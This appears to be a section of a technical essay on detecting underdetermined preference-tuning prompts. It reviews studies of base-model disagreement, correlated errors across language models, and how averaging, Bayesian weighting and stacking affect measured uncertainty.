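The most direct evidence about base models is about next-token prediction. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues gave recent web text to groups of two or three base models. The true next-token probabilities are unknown, so they used a larger or better model as a reference for each group and measured how far the group's predictions were from it. They then checked whether the group's disagreement or the entropy of a single member better predicted this error.

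The disagreement measure is a variant of Jensen–Shannon divergence that averages log probabilities instead of probabilities. The table shows how much of the variance in error each measure explained for the largest models tested in each family.

| Base models | What differs within the group | One model's entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Random seed | 27% | 35% |
| DataDecide | Random seed | 13% | 27% |
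| Delphi | Random seed | 12% | 35% |
| Qwen | Model generation (2.5 and 3) | 10% | 54% |

Disagreement predicted mistakes better than entropy did in all four families, although it left most of the variance unexplained in three of them. For the researchers' own small models, which predict text one byte at a time, entropy did better at every size. The Qwen result needs some caution because the reference, Qwen2.5-72B, is a larger model from the same family as those it was used to evaluate. Any errors it shares with them don't show up in the comparison.

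Disagreement was higher on music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and formal proofs than on web text. This supports the idea that base models diverge on material unfamiliar to them, but material missing from the preference data may still be familiar to them. For example, family quarrels are absent from preference data about cooking but common on the web, so base models may know the subject well and give similar advice, even though no labeller has judged any advice about it.

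The amount of disagreement also depends on which models are compared. Across the families of public models, disagreement fell by roughly 24% to 37% for each tenfold increase in size, so a threshold chosen with small models would flag too few prompts with large ones. Shared training also reduces disagreement. In the byte-level models, two copies that separated halfway through pretraining are predicted to disagree about 63% less than two models trained independently. Two base models from one developer may therefore be a poor pair if the second was trained further from an early version of the first.

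### Confident mistakes

Hamidieh and colleagues studied models' answers rather than their next-token predictions on web pages. They gave 100 prompts from each of ten tasks to five tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. A larger Llama model judged whether the responses were correct.

Self-consistency, the usual way to estimate uncertainty from a single model, treats an answer as reliable if the model repeats it. This fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore examined the 5% of responses that were most self-consistent. Even among these, disagreement with the other models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

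They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows averages over the five models for seven of the tasks.

| Task | Self-inconsistency | Disagreement | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
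| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| AmbigQA (some questions are ambiguous) | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| XSum (summaries of news articles) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Adding disagreement to self-inconsistency raised the AUROC on all of these datasets, by up to 0.15 on HotpotQA. Taking more samples from a single model was less effective. On TriviaQA, one response from each of five models identified Llama's errors with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for 20 responses from Llama alone. Comparing a model with slightly altered copies of itself generally helped less than comparing it with models from other families.

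But disagreement alone predicted mistakes about as well as guessing on four of the seven tasks. Total uncertainty did better because it also counts each model's own inconsistency, and a model that keeps changing its answer to a factual question often lacks the knowledge to answer it. A developer looking for underdetermined prompts can't rely on that inconsistency. When a user asks for a poem, the model should write a different one each time, so total uncertainty would be high for a reason unrelated to missing data.

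Disagreement predicts mistakes best when a question has one right answer, because models that answer correctly then agree, while models that answer incorrectly tend to make different mistakes. Across the datasets, disagreement identified errors better the more the models succeeded on the same questions (a correlation of 0.72), and worse the more each model succeeded on questions that the others failed (−0.72).

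Summarisation lacks this convergence, because an article has many good summaries. The models were also unequal, with Qwen's summaries passing the judge 48% of the time and the other models' between 12% and 20%. When Qwen's summary passed, the others had usually written worse ones, so disagreement was higher for its correct summaries than for its incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.31. The improvement in the table came from weaker models such as Mistral, which rose from 0.48 to 0.73, while Qwen and Llama fell slightly. A summary also counted as correct only if the judge scored its match to the reference above 0.9 out of 1, so some "mistakes" may have been good summaries that differed from the reference.

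### When a second model reads the answer

Gorbett and Jana tested cross-model perplexity with seven tuned models of 270 million to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, its mean AUROC for identifying mistakes was 0.73 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own entropy, and it did better in 12 of the pairs. In the most striking case, OLMo's own entropy was no better than guessing (0.50), while Qwen's perplexity on OLMo's answers reached 0.90.

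The next table gives averages for pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points. Its last column shows a simpler check, in which the second model answers the question itself and the developer compares the two answers.

| Benchmark | Own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy | Answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA with a passage to read | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
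| TriviaQA without a passage | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Perplexity scored lower than the model's own entropy on both versions of TriviaQA. On the version with a passage, perplexity averaged 0.66 and entropy 0.73 over all pairs, including those with similar accuracy. The worst case was Mistral checked by Qwen, where perplexity scored 0.42 and Mistral's own entropy 0.85. The two models were almost equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana suggest that they had the same gaps in knowledge. Perplexity can also penalise a correct answer if the second model would have phrased it differently.

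Comparing the answers themselves beat perplexity on all four benchmarks. It takes more compute, because the second model has to write an answer, but this is manageable for a few thousand prompts. The 0.90 on school maths is less relevant than it looks, because Qwen solved 90% of those problems and was the second model in many of the pairs, so an answer that differed from Qwen's was very likely wrong. In every pair, the second model was at least as accurate as the first. No base model is a comparably reliable judge of personal questions, such as whether to apologise to one's sister.

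The MMLU results are more encouraging because a larger accuracy gap between the two models didn't make perplexity more informative, and some of the best results came from models of similar size but different families. On TriviaQA, however, a stronger second model helped.

Both studies show that comparing models trained by different developers can expose a confident error that one model's own probabilities hide. A similar benefit seems plausible for preferences. If one base model answers "apologise first" 95% of the time, its probabilities don't reveal that another answers "give it time" just as often. But all the models in these experiments were instruction-tuned, which teaches them to answer in a similar format, and the questions had known right answers. Untuned models would add the noise from format and unfinished questions, and many preference-tuning prompts have no single right answer.

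### Questions with several good answers

Goloburda, Nakov and Panov (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, isolated the effect of having several right answers. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set had one right answer, the second had several, and the third left out necessary information, so the model ought to ask what the user meant. An example of the second kind is "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."

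One study tested 16 ways of estimating uncertainty from a single model, scoring each from 0 (no better than rejecting answers at random) to 1 (rejecting the worst answers first). Every method's average score was lower on questions with several right answers. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures their spread across the groups, fell from 0.589 to 0.429. Correct answers looked uncertain because the models divided their probability among several of them.

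Jensen–Shannon divergence would avoid this error if all the models varied their answers in the same way. Two models that each answer "Royalists" half the time and "Parliamentarians" half the time have a divergence of zero. But if one always answers "Royalists" and the other always answers "Parliamentarians", the divergence is 1 bit, the maximum, although both are right and few labellers would care which they got. The measure subtracts the variety within each model's answers, which doesn't help when each model usually gives a different right answer.

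Questions with missing information caused the opposite error. The models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and answered confidently, so their uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Comparing several models could reveal the ambiguity only if they chose different interpretations.

Many prompts in preference data have more than one correct answer. In *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), three annotators looked at 150 pairs of responses from six preference datasets and judged that 106 of the prompts were of this kind. One of the paper's examples is "What's the best season of the year?" The annotators also estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. A widely used reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for prompts with a single correct answer, but only 0.57 for prompts with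 several.

The sample is small, and Padmakumar and colleagues didn't compare base models, but their result shows why disagreement about the best season is hard to interpret. If one base model favours autumn and another summer, labellers may also be evenly divided, and more labels would not change that split.

A second check could sort the flagged prompts by why the answers disagree. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), another language model is given a set of conflicting answers and classifies the cause as an unclear question, a lack of knowledge in the first model, or both. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) compares possible readings of the question instead of answers, because answers also vary with the model's knowledge and the randomness of sampling. Its average AUROC for detecting ambiguity was only 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Still,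 *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that information about ambiguity improved error prediction for every model, dataset and uncertainty measure tested.

Padmakumar and colleagues estimated how divided people would be by asking a language model to choose between the same two responses ten times. Applying this method to flagged prompts could separate questions like "autumn or summer?", where the simulated votes should be split, from questions where they are nearly unanimous. But the votes come from a language model with its own pretraining, so a unanimous vote may only reflect that model's preference.

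### How many warnings would be right

Most warnings are wrong when few prompts are underdetermined, as the earlier example with disagreement rates of 80% and 30% showed. Suppose 10 of 100 prompts are underdetermined, and a stricter threshold catches 70% of them but wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It then gives 25 warnings, 18 of which are wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
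| Underdetermined | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Settled by the preference data | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Only 7 of the 25 flags (28%) are right, and this example is optimistic. Catching 70% with 20% false alarms requires an AUROC of about 0.83, assuming the disagreement scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. With the 0.73 that Gorbett and Jana report for MMLU, the warning would catch about 5 of the 10 and still wrongly flag 18, so about 22% of flags would be right.

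An even stricter threshold makes a larger share of flags correct but misses more of the prompts it should flag. At an AUROC of 0.83, a threshold that wrongly flags only 5% of the settled prompts would catch about 4 of the 10, and nearly half of its flags would be right.

Recognising questions with several good answers might help more. Suppose 15 of the 18 false alarms come from such questions, and a second check removes 12 of those false alarms along with one of the 7 correct flags. Then 6 of the remaining 12 flags would be correct.

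Whether 28% is good enough depends on what the developer does with flagged prompts. It probably is if the developer collects labels for them, because they are almost three times as likely to be underdetermined as prompts chosen at random. If the deployed model instead refuses flagged prompts or hands them over to a person, it would do so for a quarter of all prompts, usually unnecessarily, and would still answer 3 of the 10 underdetermined prompts as usual.

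## When do models agree although the preference data say nothing?

In the last example, the warning missed three of the ten underdetermined prompts because the base models gave similar answers to them. Such agreement usually comes from pretraining on largely the same text, but there is some evidence that unfamiliar input and large model size can also cause it.

### Wrong in the same way

Accurate models often agree because both are right, so a study of shared tendencies has to set those cases aside. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts only the questions that both models got wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among three wrong options would give 33%. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figure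 was 42%, against 13% by chance. These chance baselines are a little low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but a developer relying on disagreement gets no warning when models share a wrong answer, whatever the reason.

More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. In a regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy are predicted to choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss. The rate rises to 74% when both are one standard deviation more accurate, while a shared developer adds only 2 points. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, accuracy adds 5 points, less than a shared developer (7) or a shared base architecture (8). Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence, because one may be close to a copy of the other. One Google model and one from a company called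 Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for accuracy differently. Their measure, CAPA, uses the models' probabilities and has the form

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

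Observed agreement is how often two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is how often they would do so if they were unrelated and each gave the correct option its average probability, spreading the rest evenly over the wrong ones. If two models give the correct option 70% on average, on questions with four options, they would agree by chance 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 52% of the time. If they actually agree 64% of the time, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25.

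Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, though the rise was weaker among base models than among instruction-tuned ones. In a smaller comparison of models with similar size and accuracy, the base version of Falcon 3 7B had a CAPA of only 0.02 to 0.04 with base models from Meta and Mistral, compared with 0.16 to 0.17 for the instruction-tuned versions.

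This is the best reason to compare models before tuning, but the low CAPA values for base models may understate how similar they are. If two identical models answer every question with 40% probability on the correct option and 20% on each of the other three, their observed and chance agreement are both 28%, and CAPA is zero. Two uncertain models can therefore look unrelated when they are the same. The rise in similarity with capability also depends on the measure. When Goel and colleagues used a Jensen–Shannon measure, the kind most likely to serve as the warning, they found no clear trend and a lot of scatter. So it isn't established that the warning weakens as models improve on such questions.

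Models' errors are correlated even on questions with numerical answers, which leave more room to differ than choosing from a list. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough numerical estimates. The models tended to miss on the same items and in the same direction, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme items. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

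### What a different family buys

Choosing models from different families seems the obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much it should help. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two models accept false claims, and ρ the correlation between those errors. The rate at which both accept the same false claim is then

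p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept a quarter of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 6.3% of those claims. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read models' verdicts from their internal activity, and found an average correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. Those correlations would raise the rate of shared errors to 13.0% and 11.1%. The measured rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, or 8.4% and 8.9% when the classifiers were fitted another way. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer's choice of models matters far more than whether they come from different companies.

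Adding more models also helps less than pairwise correlations suggest. If three models are each wrong half the time and no two models' errors are correlated, all three could still be wrong together on anywhere from none to a quarter of the questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed together on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. This rate also overstates how often a disagreement warning would miss an error, because models that all fail may still give different wrong answers.

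Gorbett and colleagues describe a partial check for shared errors that needs no labels. They present a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both, they share at least one error. A developer could do the same with "You should apologise first" and "You should wait for her to apologise". If the base models endorse both, they agree only because they tend to say yes. The check can't help when the models endorse the same advice and reject its opposite, which is the more worrying case. A detector trained to find shared errors from the models' internal activity did better, with an AUROC of 0.82. This fell to between 0.64 and 0.66 on datasets it hadn't seen, so the detector would be least reliable on the unfamiliar prompts where a developer most needs it.

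### The same river, the same thief

All of that evidence comes from questions with a right answer. Fortier and colleagues ran a rare test of base models on a question without one. They asked three base models for metaphors, starting the text with "Sure! Happy to help." to imitate an assistant, and sampled 100 answers per topic. The table shows each model's most common answer.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
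|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |

No labeller had told these models that doubt is a shadow. If a preference dataset contained only cooking questions, it would leave all five topics open, but disagreement among the base models would give a clear warning for nostalgia and a weak one for doubt. For time, the warning would depend on which models were compared, because OLMo and Qwen agree and only Llama gives a different answer. For hope, which falls in between, the three favourites are different words, but a measure of meaning would probably count them as nearly the same idea.

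Without the opening words, Llama compared time to things as varied as a rubber band and a worm. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) found homogenised answers on only 1.0% of 200 questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B, against 28.5% for the instruction-tuned version. A plain prompt may therefore hide a base model's strong tendency towards one answer, which tuning will then bring out. Prompting base models in the style of an assistant should give a better preview of the tuned model's answers, although Fortier and colleagues found that the most common answer sometimes changed after tuning.

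### Falling back on a default

Shared training text explains why models agree on subjects it covers well. They could also agree on poorly covered subjects, for a different reason. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that a network's outputs often drifted towards one fixed answer as inputs became less like the training data. That answer was close to the best guess possible without using the input. For a classifier trained on reviews of which 60% are positive, the best such guess is a 60% chance that a review is positive.

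They trace this to how each layer of the network multiplies its input by weights that respond mainly to patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input contains fewer of those patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer, and the output comes mostly from the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In trained networks, those constants together produce roughly the best guess possible without seeing the input.

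Two networks trained on the same labels have the same best guess when they can't use the input, so their disagreement can vanish where the data are scarcest. Say both have a default output of 0.6, and on a familiar input the signal adds 0.3 in one network and subtracts 0.2 in the other, giving outputs of 0.9 and 0.4. If only a tenth of the signal remains on an unfamiliar input, the outputs are 0.63 and 0.58, and a developer would see two models that nearly agree.

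The pattern held across eight datasets, but seven contained images, and the only one with text used a small model to classify Amazon reviews. There were exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to fool the network. The pattern isn't universal in theory either. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that far from the data, the outputs of simple networks with a common type of unit follow straight lines instead of approaching a constant. Two such networks with different slopes would disagree more as inputs moved farther from the data. If they had learned the same slope, they would agree on ever more extreme outputs, which better describes the reward models that all approved of overlong summaries.

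A reward model that did fall back on a constant, giving every response the same score, would imply no preference, because only differences between scores count in the Bradley–Terry formula. An ensemble of such reward models would show no disagreement and seem certain. But by the formula for the tuned optimum, equal rewards leave the base model's odds unchanged, so disagreement between the base models would remain in the tuned models. Comparing base models would then give a correct warning that comparing reward models missed.

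Later work confirms part of this for language models. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice and trivia questions, changing only the labels of questions that the pretrained model knew little about. When half of those labels were B and half were C, the tuned model's answers to other obscure questions moved towards an even split between B and C. When the labels were "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that answer. Similarly, when all the obscure training examples had a reward of 1, the reward model gave high scores to obscure wrong answers as well.

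The default in these experiments came only from the obscure part of the fine-tuning data. Two base models that learn from the same labels might well acquire the same default, and then agree after tuning for a reason unrelated to the prompt. However, this study varied how much the pretrained model knew about a question, while keeping the test questions similar to the fine-tuning data. An underdetermined prompt can instead be familiar to the base models but not covered by the labels.

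The evidence from base models is mixed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared Pythia models that differed only in their seed, using the KL divergence between their next-token predictions. Early in training, between about steps 16 and 256, the models became sharply more alike. They had learned how common each word is but not how to use the context, so they all made the same uninformed prediction. Agreement of this kind would defeat the warning, because the models would agree even where preference tuning was extrapolating. As the models learned to use context, they moved apart again while their predictions kept improving.

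But this agreement didn't last. By the end of training, models agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but were further apart on rare words than before training began. Finished base models therefore seem to disagree more where they had little pretraining data, at least at the sizes tested, 14 to 410 million parameters. A shared fallback seems to be a bigger problem for ensembles of reward models than for comparisons of base models.

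### Do larger models disagree less?

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) gives a reason to expect measured disagreement to shrink as models grow, even if they have learned nothing new. The argument starts with groups of models. If half of a large set of small models are certain of "apologise first" and half are certain of "give it time", the Jensen–Shannon divergence across individual models is 1 bit, the maximum. If the models are instead averaged in random groups of 100, nearly every group is split close to 50–50, give or take about 5 points, and the divergence between groups is only about 0.007 bits.

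Nobody has found out which advice is better. The disagreement has moved inside the groups, where a comparison of their averages can't detect it. In general,

total disagreement = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

and as the groups get larger, the first term goes to zero. Kirsch then proposes that a wide neural network may work like such a group, because its layers average over many units. Comparing several large networks would be like comparing several averages.

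The first step is mathematical, and it held up in practice. When Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into ever larger groups, disagreement between the groups on unfamiliar images collapsed and gradually became a worse way to distinguish those images from familiar ones. The second step is a hypothesis. In networks trained to read handwritten digits, disagreement fell as the networks got wider, with little change in accuracy. Kirsch also extracted ten different smaller networks from a single wide one, and their disagreement nearly matched that of ten separately trained networks. This result fits the idea of a hidden ensemble but, as he acknowledges, doesn't prove it.

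None of these experiments used language models, for which the results are mixed. As described earlier, larger public base models disagreed less about the next token. Fehlauer and colleagues also found that larger Pythia models grew more alike late in training, while the smallest did not. But Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models disagreed more at 3 billion parameters than at 220 million.

Next-token disagreement surely falls partly because larger models predict text better, and models that approach the same correct prediction must approach each other. But learning to predict web text better doesn't teach a model what a particular group of labellers would prefer. If larger base models agree more about family quarrels, the developer loses the warning that their disagreement gave, even though the preference data still don't cover the subject.

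In the digit experiment, disagreement shrank as the networks became wider, but it became slightly better at distinguishing digits from pictures of clothing because the clothing still had higher disagreement scores. For similar networks trained on small photographs, however, another group had reported that it became significantly worse. A developer with large models should probably rank prompts by disagreement and review the highest-ranked ones instead of using a fixed threshold.

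### Independent families, and distance from the data

A natural reply to Kirsch is that the comparison should be between models from different developers, not between seeds. Developers use different text, filtering and training recipes, and averaging over units inside one network doesn't remove the resulting differences. Hamidieh and colleagues build their ensemble from different vendors' models for this reason. They warn that nearly identical members, such as noisy copies of one model, will disagree little even when they are wrong. Their results on confident mistakes support the reply, as does the finding that Llama and Gemma models kept their preferences for "Freedom" and "Love" at every size tested.

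The reply also depends on an assumption in their derivation, that the average over all the models in the pool equals the true distribution of answers. A mistake that every vendor's model makes violates this assumption, and comparing models within the pool cannot reveal the mistake. The measurements of shared errors suggest that such mistakes are common.

A developer can look for missing data more directly by measuring how far a prompt is from the labelled ones. In the linear example, bases A and C both favoured flattery, so their agreement hid the gap. Suppose again that the pull towards the starting weights counts as much as one labelled pair. Standard regression theory then gives the uncertainty that remains about a comparison:

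uncertainty = Δh² / (1 + N_h) + Δf² / (1 + N_f)

Here Δh and Δf are the differences in helpfulness and flattery between the two responses, and N_h and N_f are the sums of the squares of those differences over the labelled pairs. This simple form requires that no labelled pair differs in both features. After nine labelled pairs that each differ by one unit of helpfulness, a new comparison of the same kind has an uncertainty of 1/10. A comparison that differs by one unit of flattery has an uncertainty of 1, because N_f is still zero. Unlike base disagreement, this measure flags the flattery prompt without a second base model, and it would stop flagging it once labellers had compared enough flattering responses.

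Real prompts don't come with a list of features, so a developer needs another way to measure how far they are from the labelled prompts. In their 2023 work on extrapolation, Kang and colleagues measured distance by training a small classifier to distinguish the training data from new data. An average output of 0.5 means it can't distinguish them, and 1 means it always can. They scored whole datasets, but a developer could train the same kind of classifier on labelled prompts and users' prompts, then use its output to score each prompt. The shrinking signal inside the network might serve as a second indicator. The obscurity score in the 2024 work on hallucination would not work, because it measures how well the pretrained model can answer a question, not how close the question is to the labelled ones.

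Measuring distance from the labelled data can also mislead. A classifier would easily separate family quarrels from recipes, although labellers' preference for clear answers may carry over from one to the other. It might also place a new cooking question very close to the labelled ones when its two candidate responses differ only in flattery. To catch that, the developer has to measure the distance of response pairs as well as prompts, using features that capture flattery. Kang and colleagues studied the classifier and the shrinking signal almost entirely on images, so it is unknown how well either would find gaps in real preference data.

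Still, disagreement and distance should fail for different reasons, so flagging a prompt when either one is high would catch more underdetermined prompts. In the earlier example of 100 prompts, disagreement catches 7 of the 10 underdetermined prompts and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 settled ones. If a distance measure independently catches 60% of the underdetermined prompts and wrongly flags 20% of the settled ones, the two together would catch about 9 of the 10. But they would also flag about 32 settled prompts, and only 21% of the flags would be right, down from 28% with disagreement alone. The extra false flags are acceptable if the developer only uses the flags to choose which prompts to label.

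## Does averaging or stacking expose the uncertainty better?

A developer can combine several base models' predictions for the same prompt into one. The weights largely determine whether this makes missing preference data easier to notice. Weights that improve predictions on labelled prompts can give almost no weight to a model that disagrees with the others, so the developer loses that disagreement as a warning about unlabelled prompts.

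### Three ways to choose the weights

Averaging, Bayesian model averaging and stacking all produce a mixture, in which each model's probability for a response counts in proportion to its weight:

mixture probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

The models' weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Averaging gives each of the K models a weight of 1/K, regardless of the data. Bayesian model averaging sets each model's weight to the probability that it is the true model, given the data and assuming that one of the K models is true. If the models have equal prior probabilities, each weight is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the entire dataset.

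Stacking looks for the mixture that best predicts held-out data. With the log score, it solves

maximise over w: (1/n) · Σᵢ log(Σ_k w_k · p_k(yᵢ))

Here p_k(yᵢ) is the probability that model k gives to observation i after training on all the other observations. A base model has not trained on any preference data, so we don't need to leave any observations out.

Suppose two models predict ten preference labels. On seven of them, the first model gives the observed label a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. On the other three, the figures are reversed. Bayesian model averaging multiplies each model's probabilities across the ten labels, which favours the first model by 9⁴, or 6,561, to 1. Under stacking, a weight of w on the first model gives the seven labels a probability of 0.1 + 0.8w and the other three 0.9 − 0.8w. The log score is highest when the seven labels have a probability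 of 0.7, so w is 0.75.

| Method | Weight on the first model | Typical probability of the observed label | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.50 | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| Stacking | 0.75 | 54% | 0.41 bits |
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.9998 | 47% | under 0.001 bits |

The typical probability is the geometric mean over the ten labels, and disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence calculated with each method's own weights. With 100 labels in the same proportions, the stacking weight would still be 0.75, but the Bayesian odds would be about 10³⁸ to 1.

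### Why Bayesian weights settle on one model

Such confidence is justified if one of the models produced the data. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which none did. The data come from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1, and the eight candidate models are normal distributions with the same standard deviation and whole-number means from 1 to 8. The candidate centred on 3 is the closest. Each observation adds on average (0.6² − 0.4²)/2 = 0.1 to its log-odds against the candidate centred on 4. The odds are typically about 150 to 1 after 50 observations and about 22,000 to 1 after 100, so Bayesian model averaging ends up giving nearly all the weight to a model that is wrong.

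In this example, stacking produces a mixture of roughly 60% of the candidate centred on 3 and 40% of the one centred on 4. The mixture is slightly too wide to match the true distribution, but it predicted new data better than the Bayesian average except in extremely small samples.

No base model is the true source of people's preferences, so Bayesian weights on base models would have the same problem. Long responses would make it worse, because small differences in style add up. If one base model gave every token 5% more probability than another did, ten 100-token responses would favour it by about 10²¹ to 1.

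*Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two kinds of weight. A Bayesian weight estimates the chance that a model is true, while a stacking weight is roughly the chance that the model predicts a given observation best, provided that the models' predictions are well separated. The probabilities that base models assign to whole responses are usually well separated, so a base model's stacking weight should be close to the share of held-out responses that it predicts best.

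Stacking also has a theoretical guarantee. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, prove that, as the data grow, the average leave-one-out error approaches the expected error on the next observation, even if the true model is not among the candidates. Minimising the first therefore amounts to minimising the second. But the guarantee covers only more data of the same kind. According to the 2021 work, the held-out score no longer estimates the right quantity when the inputs change, for example from cooking questions to family quarrels.

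### Good predictions can hide a dissenting model

Predicting well and showing disagreement are separate aims, and weights that help with one can undermine the other. Suppose three base models give "apologise first" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and stacking on cooking data has given them weights of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02.

| Weights | Probability of "apologise first" | Entropy of the mixture | Disagreement |
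|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 63% | 0.95 bits | 0.48 bits (0.33 nats) |
| 0.70, 0.28, 0.02 (stacking) | 88% | 0.52 bits | 0.05 bits (0.03 nats) |
| 1, 0, 0 (one model alone) | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0 |

Averaging with equal weights exposes the disagreement, and stacking reduces the measured disagreement by about 90%. This reduction doesn't depend on the exact probabilities. A model with a weight of 0.02 can't raise the divergence above 0.14 bits, even if it puts all its probability on one answer and the other two models put all of theirs on the opposite answer.

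The entropy of the mixture doesn't show whether the models disagree, since it would also be 0.95 bits if all three predicted 63%. A developer therefore has to keep the individual predictions as well as the average.

The third model's low weight would be reasonable for a prompt about cooking, but the cooking data don't show that its advice about families is worse. Stacking learns its weights on prompts with preference data, while the warning is meant for prompts without any. Yao and colleagues (2021) show how this can go wrong, using two fits of the same regression, one of which followed the training data more closely. Ordinary stacking gave more weight to the closer fit, which extrapolated less reliably.

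Stacking also can't determine the weights of models that predict the preference data equally well but differ on underdetermined prompts. If all three base models gave the same probability as each other for each cooking label, every set of weights would have the same score. The mixture's probability for "apologise first" could then be anything from 10% to 90%, and the disagreement anything from zero to 0.53 bits, depending on where the optimiser stopped.

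Stacking can give extreme weights to models that are similar. If the two models in the ten-label example gave probabilities of 80% and 20% instead of 90% and 10%, the stacking weight on the first would rise from 0.75 to 0.83. At 70% and 30% it would reach 1, and the second model would get no weight even though it still predicted three of the ten labels better. Yao and colleagues described the same pattern in 2021 and noted that Bayesian weights become less extreme as the models become more alike.

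Something similar happened with real data in the 2017 work, which combined 48 regressions of US Senate voting. Two of the predictors were closely related measures of how well the candidates' positions suited voters, and no regression included both. Stacking gave almost no weight to any regression with one of the two. This may be harmless for predicting votes, but a base model that adds nothing on cooking questions may be the only one that differs on advice about a quarrel.

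### When equal weights mislead

The best argument for stacking is that, with equal weights, each weak model a developer adds can cause more false alarms. If the third base model in the example is small and badly trained, its 10% may be a poor estimate, in which case the 0.48 bits of disagreement would be a false alarm. This happened in Hamidieh and colleagues' summarisation test, where the weaker models' summaries made Qwen's good summaries look suspicious.

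Equal weighting also treats near-copies as independent models. Two models that assign an outcome probabilities of 90% and 10% have a disagreement of 0.53 bits. With nine copies of the first model and one of the second, this falls to 0.21 bits, although the copies add no information. In 2017, Yao and colleagues tested this by adding copies of the candidate centred on 4, with the sample size fixed at 15. Bayesian model averaging put more weight on the copied model and predicted worse, whereas stacking's predictions stayed the same apart from numerical noise. Copies matter for base models because developers often build on one another's work. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies that made almost identical errors.

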